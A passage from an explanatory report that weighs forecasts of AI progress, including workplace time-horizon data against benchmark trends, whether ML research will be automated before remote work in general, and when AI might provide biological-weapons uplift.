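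Some forecasters have also been too cautious. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the agreement among forecasters in November is weaker evidence than it looks, because they belong to a small community and were reacting to the same report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the redacted report "is missing too much".

The strongest challenge to the short forecasts comes from workplace data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that OpenAI's real-world time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend had projected. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

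Workplace data can also understate progress, because people tend to give better models harder assignments. Success rates may then stay flat even as the models become more useful. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same sample of real tasks. Even so, if horizons on real work keep growing slowly, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 becomes much less likely, because such a system would also have to do messy real-world work.

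### Which threshold comes first

AI research is mostly remote work, so an AI that could do every remote job could also do AI research. It is therefore uncertain which will come first only if the threshold for remote work is set lower than every job. For example, AI could become able to do half of remote jobs by handling routine work and still be unable to run a research programme.

Several things favour ML research being automated before remote work in general. It involves a lot of coding, which current models do well, and many of its results are easy to score. AI companies also have a strong incentive to automate their own work first. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by the time the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%. Many of the projects that agents fail involve video or 3D design, which AI researchers rarely need.

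Erdil disagrees, and sees no reason why AI R&D should be much easier to automate than remote work in general. He thinks people underrate how messy a researcher's job is. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees gives him some support, since Epoch's work is research. METR's doubling doesn't refute him, because AI can speed research up a great deal while people still do an essential part of it. AI will therefore probably speed up research substantially before it can do most remote work, and may already have begun to, but it is much less certain that AI will fully automate research before then.

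The gap between automating ML research and automating remote work could be short. Cotra expects AI that has surpassed people in research to learn new skills from far less data, which might make most remote jobs automatable soon afterwards. Erdil instead expects shortages of computing power and real-world data to hold research back until AI has automated much of the economy. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for several months without much growth in computing power.

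Biological uplift could come earlier, because AI doesn't have to work alone when a trained scientist supplies the laboratory and practical skill. Models passed the VCT level in 2025, when the best agent completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Anthropic also treats its leading models as able to help with known weapons. AI may therefore have crossed this threshold for some PhD students, though no published trial has tested this.

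Help with novel weapons is more likely to arrive around the same time as automated research, since Anthropic's threshold requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. But a model that can automate ML research might still be unable to provide that help. It can test a new training method on a computer within hours, while a biological experiment may take weeks and require materials that a supplier refuses to sell.
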